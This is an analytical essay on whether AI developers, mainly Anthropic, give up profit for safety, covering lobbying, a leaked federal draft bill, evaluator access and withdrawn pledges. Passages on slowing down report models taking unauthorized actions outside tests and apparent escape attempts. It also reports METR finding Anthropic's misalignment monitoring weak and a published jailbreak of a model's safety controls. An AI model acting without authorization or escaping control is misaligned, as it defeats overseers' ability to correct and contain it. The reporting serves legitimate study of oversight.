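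Anthropic was less enthusiastic at first about New York's RAISE Act. When legislators passed it in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized its definitions and said large fines for technical mistakes could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. SB 53 was due to take effect on 1 January, so complying with New York's law as well would add little to their costs.

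Republicans in Congress had meanwhile proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports Amodei's objection that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze, which could leave it with no regulator. He asked for a national transparency standard instead. OpenAI had already asked the White House for federal rules that would override the states'. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google and Meta, among others, were urging senators to pass the moratorium. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

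Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is better evidence of a commitment to safety than its support for SB 53. Anthropic could read SB 53 and calculate what it would cost. The moratorium would have protected developers from a decade of unwritten laws, and Anthropic couldn't know whether those laws would suit it. It may still have expected the laws to burden its competitors more, because it already disclosed more than most of them did. The lopsided vote also suggests that the moratorium would have failed without Anthropic's help, although several senators changed sides only at the end.

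### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that gives companies a simpler way to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

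Signing is weak evidence of a safety commitment because the act had already passed and applied to all five companies whether or not they signed. Any that refused had to show compliance another way. The code may also have been harder for Meta to follow, because a developer can't easily monitor or withdraw a model that runs on other people's computers. xAI's decision to sign one chapter shows at least that its objections to the code were mainly about something other than safety, although signing may simply have been the easiest way to satisfy regulators.

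### State bills in 2026

By 2026 some states were considering laws that required more than transparency. Amodei says in his post that Anthropic pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing Illinois's SB 315, which he considers the strongest AI law in the country. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* treats the Illinois law as a setback for opponents of regulation, who had spent the previous year trying to keep Congress from acting.

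OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed over liability in Illinois. OpenAI supported another bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from being sued over catastrophes they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it, even though it already published such reports and would have gained the same protection as its rivals for little extra work. Its opposition is therefore reasonably good evidence of a commitment to safety, unless it thought the bill would fail anyway. Anthropic (2026) took the same position at the federal level in its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal published alongside Amodei's June essay. Under the framework, obeying federal rules would not give a company immunity from state lawsuits.

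AI developers split most clearly in Massachusetts, where the state senate considered requiring large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies about the proposal.

This comparison is close to ideal because all three companies sell similar products and can afford evaluators, so differences in size don't explain much. The proposal also went beyond what any of them was doing, since the Future of Life Institute found in July that almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. A company releasing a new model every few months would have had little time between assessments.

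But Anthropic had already promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access, so the law would probably have added less to its costs than to Google's or OpenAI's. Its support is still meaningful, because it volunteered for the access before any law required it. But the promise and the endorsement aren't independent evidence, because even a company that cared only about profit would want its competitors to bear an expense it had already accepted.

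### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had published its framework only four months earlier, so this is the best available case for outsiders to compare a developer's private text with its public position.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The model would have had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to prove this to a federal court. If officials thought a new model had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year,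 a court might have agreed with them and still decided that the danger wasn't imminent.

Independent evaluators would register with the department and check developers' models and practices. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Confidential draft, October |
|---|---|---|
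| Evaluators | Licensing, and a rating and assignment system so that developers can't choose the most lenient | Registration, with no licensing or standards |
| Blocking a model | Government can block dangerous releases | Commerce must persuade a court that the danger is imminent |
| State laws | Narrow pre-emption, with doubts resolved in the states' favor | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

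The draft departed from the framework mainly by leaving out the protections against "evaluator shopping", not by having developers pay the evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework already expected developers to hire evaluators, who could have no financial ties to them, presumably apart from the fee. In his June proposals, Amodei had also wanted governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

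This omission made the pre-emption clause more serious. Under the framework, a federal licensing system would have replaced state rules for evaluators. The draft would have removed those rules without setting federal standards. It would probably also have overridden the Massachusetts proposal and the three state transparency laws that Anthropic had supported.

### The critics' case

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill then before Congress, and found it much weaker. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that courts would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.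 The courts would also decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules. That would be a serious weakness, because AI changes every few months.

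Hashim thought the draft, though weaker than FRONTIER in some respects, had better rules for company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Even so, he thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

Anthropic had a particular reason to fear government power over releases. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to force it to take its two most advanced models offline, and Anthropic responded that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process. The draft gives companies strong protection against an official who acts for political reasons. A company could want that protection whether it was committed to safety or cared only about its revenue.

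### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied a few days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and disputes most of it. Cimino said the draft put the framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see what it might look like as a bill. He said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out whether the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing could become law.

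Cimino said Congress should pre-empt state safety laws only in return for a very strong national standard, and that Anthropic would revise the text. He said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating developers' ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere. That reluctance is a practical reason to include some pre-emption, but it doesn't explain why the clause was broader than the framework's.

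Cimino defended using courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He compared the procedure with emergency orders against unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and agreed that the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers unchanged. The damage thresholds came directly from California law, though he thought it was probably time to reconsider them.

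Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with an advanced AI system might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to block a model first and defend its decision in court soon afterward. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be the evaluator, which the company would have chosen.

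The draft borrowed California's thresholds but used them for a different purpose, which weakens the borrowing as a defense. In SB 53 the thresholds help determine which risks a developer has to plan for and report, whereas in the draft they would have determined when the government could act. They would therefore have protected companies in a way that they don't in California.

### Amodei's account of the draft

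Amodei's December post went further than Cimino's reply. According to 凤凰网's translation, he took responsibility for Anthropic's mistakes in packaging the text so that it looked like a complete bill and making the pre-emption clause too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft himself because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with legislators, as he had with SB 1047.

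Amodei also said that congressional offices had asked for the text, and that he had told his staff to go ahead because he wanted to show that Anthropic was serious and wasn't just using the framework to pose in public. He had not read the draft himself, which makes this explanation less convincing. He published the essays under his own name but left the draft to his staff, even though a draft constrains a company more than an essay does, because legislators can copy it into law.

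The post says that Anthropic has advocated exactly the same things in private as in public. That may be what Amodei intended, but he had just conceded that the text his staff gave to Congress was too broad on pre-emption, one of the most contested issues in AI policy.

His more substantial argument was that an agency that can block any model it likes doesn't have to follow a disciplined process and may end up approving models more easily. An agency that must justify itself to a court, he wrote, is often more rigorous in practice. He offered this as an example of a position that looks self-interested but comes from experience of training and releasing models.

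The argument is plausible for routine decisions, since an official who must defend a decision has reason to gather evidence. But it would hold even if the government could act before the court ruled. Mowshowitz's alternative would also make officials justify themselves to a judge, but the model would be unavailable in the meantime. The argument also doesn't explain why the draft barred courts from deferring to the department's judgment.

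### Carelessness or self-interest?

Careless drafting should produce some mistakes that hurt Anthropic, but on evaluators, blocking and pre-emption, the draft either fell short of the framework or filled in its details to the company's advantage. If carelessness were equally likely to make each provision too strict or too lenient, and the three were independent, all three would favor the company one time in eight. They were probably not independent, because the same people wrote them, and a company's lawyers may protect it out of habit without anyone deciding to weaken the bill. The stronger rules on security and automated research also suggest that the drafters weren't trying to make the bill meaningless.

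The draft is therefore some evidence against Anthropic's commitment to safety, but much weaker evidence than a secret campaign against its own framework would be. It is stronger evidence about how the company works. The first text written by the staff who dealt with Congress was less ambitious than the company's public proposals, and outside critics noticed this before its chief executive did.

Within days of the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite its pre-emption clause, whereas Philip Morris kept fighting for its own behind the scenes. In December Amodei said that federal law should serve mainly as a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter. But Anthropic made these concessions only after the leak, so they don't show what it would have accepted if the draft had stayed private.

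### Public and private positions at other developers

The best-known gap between OpenAI's public statements and its lobbying concerns the EU AI Act. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to narrow the act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 weren't inherently high-risk, a label that would have brought strict requirements. The version the European Parliament approved in 2023 didn't treat them as high-risk, though it gave their developers other duties.

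The paper and Altman's Senate testimony conflict less than they first appear to. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before he testified, and he asked for licenses for models much more capable than GPT-3. The company also said that officials had asked for its comments. But both positions would have left the product OpenAI was then selling lightly regulated. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the act, then withdrew the remark within days.

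OpenAI's more recent federal proposal has a problem like the one in Anthropic's draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the proposal relies on evaluation methods, measures of dangerous capabilities and certified assessors that don't yet exist. Congress could override state laws immediately, but the federal system to replace them would take years to build. OpenAI published this proposal, so it isn't hidden lobbying, and critics could object to it before any legislator relied on it.

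Google has long said publicly that governments should regulate AI, and it signed the European code. Its opposition to SB 1047 and the reported lobbying for the moratorium suggest that it mainly wants national rules to replace state ones. Meta's public and private positions seem closer, because it has openly opposed many of the same laws. Observers can believe what Meta says about regulation without concluding that it is committed to safety.

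Musk supported SB 1047, which would have applied to his company xAI, but xAI later sued California over a law requiring developers to describe their training data. The lawsuit isn't strong evidence that his support was insincere, because a company can support safety testing and still object to describing its training data.

The table applies the four questions to the main positions. Some of the answers are judgments on incomplete evidence, particularly those about private lobbying.

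| Position | Did the law demand more than the company did? | Was it harder on rivals? | Could the company change the outcome? | Did private lobbying match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for licensing, 2023 | Yes | Yes, especially startups | Hardly | Only partly |
| Anthropic for SB 1047 | Yes | Not clearly | Not alone | Yes, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI, Google and Meta against SB 1047 | Yes | Not clearly | Probably | No known gap |
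| Anthropic for SB 53 | Barely | Yes, those that disclosed less | Somewhat | Yes, by Amodei's account |
| Anthropic against the moratorium | The moratorium would have blocked such laws | Future state laws might have been | Slightly | Yes at the time, less so in 2026 |
| OpenAI for SB 3444 | Hardly | No | Unclear | No known gap |
| Anthropic for the Massachusetts proposal | Yes | Probably | Possibly | No, its federal draft would have overridden it |

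"No known gap" is weak praise. A leak revealed Anthropic's draft, and its competitors may have circulated worse ones that nobody has published.

### The federal bills now in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began in June 2026 as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a section-by-section reading of all 269 pages, judged it the best-drafted federal AI bill so far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, agreed that it was the best framework anyone had proposed, but thought it pre-empted state laws so broadly that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

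Both Anthropic's draft and FRONTIER as introduced in July would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, so Anthropic can fairly say it wasn't alone in offering this trade. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that Congress was negotiating pre-emption in exchange for online safety rules, a deal that would have given AI safety advocates little. At the time, Anthropic asked for any pre-emption to be "surgical".

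Proposals in Congress have since become stricter. According to Transformer's December survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws, and two newer proposals wouldn't override them either. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models.

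Amodei's post doesn't endorse or reject any of the three by name. It promises that Anthropic will support bills, or seek changes to them, according to how well they fit five measures: internal risk assessments, compulsory tests and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods before companies use new models to build their successors, and limits on the pace of development when safety requires them. Anthropic already admits outside evaluators, so supporting the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be a relatively small concession. Supporting the MONITOR Act would be harder, because Anthropic would have to wait for approval before selling a new model, and officials could withhold that approval without first going to court.

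## What have developers given up for safety, and which pledges have they withdrawn?

Anthropic has borne more visible costs for safety than its competitors, though most were small compared with its revenue. It has also withdrawn its most demanding pledge, which was to stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

What observers can learn from a sacrifice depends on its size, whether a company that cared only about profit would also have made it, and whether the developer can reverse it once people stop paying attention.

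Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. He linked to a list of examples he had posted in an argument with Calvin of Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had listed nine examples to the contrary, including $500 billion in computing deals and heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for a slower pace.

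Both men chose examples that suited their arguments, so the length of each list shows little. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had made real sacrifices, but that in several cases other considerations had forced it to make them.

### The Pentagon contract

The dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of Anthropic accepting a loss that a purely commercial company would probably have avoided. Early in 2026 Anthropic asked for a written promise that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would discourage defense contractors from using its products. Anthropic didn't drop its request and lost a $200 million contract, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026).

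The contract was worth about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, which Huxiu puts at $9 billion. The label could cost much more, because it could affect sales to any company that works for the Pentagon. Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused, so the refusal is better evidence than an unforeseen loss would be.

The cost to Anthropic has also lasted. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, although a federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic could probably have ended the dispute early by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

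Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios. But Huxiu reports that businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, so new app users couldn't have made up for a serious loss of corporate customers. Annualized revenue still passed $60 billion by September, though nobody knows how much higher it would have been without the designation.

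OpenAI, which was in a similar position, reached a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately after Anthropic's talks failed, and said the deal limited similar uses. Observers disagree about how binding those limits are. The contrast suggests that Anthropic was willing to give up more for firm restrictions, not that OpenAI wanted none. Both negotiations concerned how customers use a model, so they are only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic would withhold a dangerous model that customers wanted to buy.

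### Holding back models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The danger was more than a marketing claim. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

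Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales before it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker version. A company without a safety commitment might also have waited, because a wave of break-ins traced to its product would have brought lawsuits and angry customers. The restriction also advertised how powerful the model was. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was also releasing some models to selected partners first. The practice therefore no longer distinguishes the two companies.

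The filters on biological questions may be better evidence that developers give up business for safety. They can block legitimate researchers as well as would-be attackers, and blocked customers have an immediate reason to try a competitor. Amodei says Anthropic introduced strong safeguards after seeing worrying results in trials and blocking possible attempts to develop weapons. He doesn't put a figure on the lost business, and Anthropic could loosen the filters gradually without outsiders noticing.

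Government restrictions differ from those developers choose for themselves. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, so the company had to disable both models for all its customers, according to The Next Web. Officials were worried about a published technique for bypassing Fable 5's safety controls. Anthropic said the technique revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities, and it sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate.

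The models returned on 1 July. Nearly three weeks without its two best products must have cost Anthropic a lot, but that loss is not evidence of its priorities, because the company had no choice and objected.

OpenAI had slightly more choice when it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But a company that needs officials' goodwill would probably agree to such a request whatever it thought about safety. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the administration's arrangements as licensing in practice. If that is right, a restricted release is no more evidence of a commitment to safety than a drug company's decision to wait for approval.

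### Letting evaluators in

By mid-October Anthropic had begun to keep its September promise on outside evaluators by bringing in a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and desks. METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings.

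Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expected to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of evaluation over five years. For Anthropic that is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Accenture makes money by helping clients adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

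Evaluators can follow a model through training and speak to staff, so the developer's loss of privacy is more serious than the expense, especially if the company breaks its own rules.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. Financial auditors must meet much stricter independence rules. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess, but no law yet sets a standard for their access or reporting.

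Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything. But METR can still make a broken promise more damaging to the company. Anthropic could easily throw the evaluators out, but people would notice, and the evaluators would keep what they had learned.

Other developers made a weaker version of the same promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Because every signatory made this pledge, it is poor evidence about any one of them. An observer can learn more from how soon each company gives evaluators access, how much it shows them and how much it removes from their reports.

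METR has already shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. On 20 October it released a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

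METR also saw examples that the public version of its review leaves out, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving evaluators access to confidential information.

Letting an outsider publish the review's criticism of Anthropic was a sacrifice that a company with more to hide would have tried harder to avoid. But the review also suggests that Anthropic's efforts had not yet achieved much safety. A developer can be willing to make sacrifices and still not know how to make its models safe.

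### Slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some training and releases this year after models took unauthorized actions outside their tests. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters, as Fortune (2026) reports.

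Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That is around 3% of the 5,300 people it employed by November, and they would otherwise have been improving its products. Still, a company that cared only about profit would also want to stop its models breaking into other people's computers. Two rivals responded very similarly, which suggests that the incidents explain their responses better than either company's values do.

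Amodei says that Anthropic's latest delay had no such trigger. On 30 November he announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the next generation needed better security and alignment than Anthropic had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was prepared to wait longer if necessary.

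The delay could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised that by 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and its release slips by the full six weeks, the company loses about $800 million in sales. Amodei also points out that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can lose its lead through even a short delay.

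The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the progress continues while the pretraining run waits, because Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

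Observers should judge Anthropic's commitment to safety by what the company thought it was giving up, but a government deciding whether it can rely on voluntary delays should look at the two to three days.

How much Anthropic gave up is also somewhat uncertain. A reader of the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a fake delay would probably prompt someone inside the company to blow the whistle. METR's staff might also notice, although checking training schedules may not be their priority. Better protection against theft also serves the company's profits, so the part of the delay spent on alignment is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up for safety.

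Anthropic also paused some model launches and began an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group estimated what each would do if developers kept to it throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up AI research:

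| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a modest rule for every new model could achieve more than a single longer delay. Lifland would go further, because he thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

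Anthropic can't recover the weeks it has already lost, but it can drop the 14-day wait at any time, and it decides which models count as advancing the frontier. The wait will be better evidence if Anthropic keeps to it when a competitor has just released a more powerful model and Anthropic has a new one that could help it catch up.

### Giving away shares

Anthropic's largest sacrifice by dollar value was the 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, that it put into a new Public Benefit Fund in October. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but giving them up has little to do with how Anthropic builds AI. The fund will give to charities and may also support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who have lost their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders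 have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, so together the pledges would be worth roughly $112 billion at the offer price.

Few companies that cared only about profit would give away $70 billion of their shares, but such a gift doesn't commit a company to safety. A founder who plans to give away a fortune may want the shares to be worth as much as possible so they can fund more charitable work, and could therefore be as reluctant as any investor to delay a profitable model.

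### Political money

AI companies and their leaders have spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. A rival network, Leading the Future, opposes strict state laws and says it wants a single national framework. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife, Anna. Meta has its own political groups, and the *New York Times* reported in February that it was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

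Anthropic's $20 million gift was less than a day's revenue at the rate it was earning at the end of 2025, so its size does not prove a commitment to safety. The gift does show which way Anthropic wanted the law to go, because helping candidates win makes strict laws more likely to pass. It is therefore stronger evidence than an endorsement of a bill that is bound to fail. But a company that expected regulation to hurt its competitors more than itself could have made the same gift as an investment.

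The gift may also have hurt Anthropic more through political hostility than through the money spent, because it put the company on the opposite side from some of the Trump administration's allies in the technology industry.

Brockman's donations were his own, and OpenAI can fairly say that they don't commit the company. But Altman has repeatedly called for regulation while OpenAI's president was one of the biggest donors to a network that fights many proposed state laws. Lawmakers trying to predict OpenAI's behavior should probably give Brockman's donations at least as much weight as Altman's calls for regulation.

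### How well did companies keep their White House pledges?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary pledges to the Biden administration. Nine others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether all 16 had kept them.

The researchers divided the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the companies' own wording. One question was whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. The researchers gave a company a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what it promised, and they ignored leaks and press reports.

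The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined a year after the first group. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the top six scores, all at least 60%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero. Meta scored zero, but it was giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect. Some of the remaining signatories mostly used other companies' models.

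A company can score low without having broken its word, because only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything, and a company can have excellent security without describing it. The scores therefore measure how much evidence companies released as well as what they did. A high score also doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, since large developers were already testing their models for dangers in 2023 and would probably have continued without being asked. Wang and colleagues recommended that, six months after making a pledge, companies report what they had done, partly to show whether the pledge had changed their behavior.

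The vague wording also made the pledges easier to keep. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which almost any company could say it had done.

### Pledges that companies withdrew

OpenAI made a much more specific pledge the same month. Over four years, it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

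Even if OpenAI had kept this pledge, it would have become less demanding as the company grew, because the 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If its total supply had then tripled each year, that amount would have been about 2% of the total by July 2025. The more serious weakness was that nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power. Outsiders learned what had happened from disappointed employees who left and talked.

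In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. It openly withdrew that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a critical account of the change, the company would now pause only if it judged both that it was leading the AI race and that the danger was material.

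Anthropic's reason was that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If careful companies stopped, it argued in the policy, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer), and the careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

The argument could be right. A company that cares only about safety might keep going if it thought its competitors were more reckless and its own pause wouldn't slow them down. But a company that cares only about profit would gladly make the same argument, so the argument is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. Anthropic could also have made it in 2023, when it made the original promise and already had competitors. Its models had since become more powerful, and a pause had become much more expensive.

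Several companies have made their restraint depend on what competitors do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and its executives cited global competition. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticizes Anthropic for offering to slow down only if every other leading developer verifiably does too. A company gives up little by making such an offer until someone builds a way to verify it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

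When a company withdraws a pledge, it gives evidence about how far its future promises can be trusted. Anthropic's policy was supposed to hold the company to its promises by making it embarrassing to break them. When Anthropic dropped the central promise, some people were angry, but customers kept buying and investors later paid record sums for its shares. Because the penalty was small, observers have reason to put less trust in Anthropic's next promise about its own conduct, unless someone else can enforce it.

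On the other hand, Anthropic later delayed its next model even though its policy probably no longer required it to. That counts slightly in its favor, because it could have used the new policy as an excuse to go ahead.

The change also helped unite Anthropic's critics. On 18 November, the day the company priced its shares, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to their newsletter. The signers included Tegmark, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster.

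Such different people probably signed for different reasons, and most of them give up very little by signing. The statement is also about whether Anthropic is safe, rather than whether it would give up profit for safety. METR's review suggests that Anthropic's safety could be uncertain even if the company were willing to give up profit for it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can rewrite its own policies, so it may bind itself more firmly by giving outsiders power over its managers. Anthropic tried to do this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust owns one special share, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. Those directors could replace a chief executive who put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives them legal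 room to do so (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

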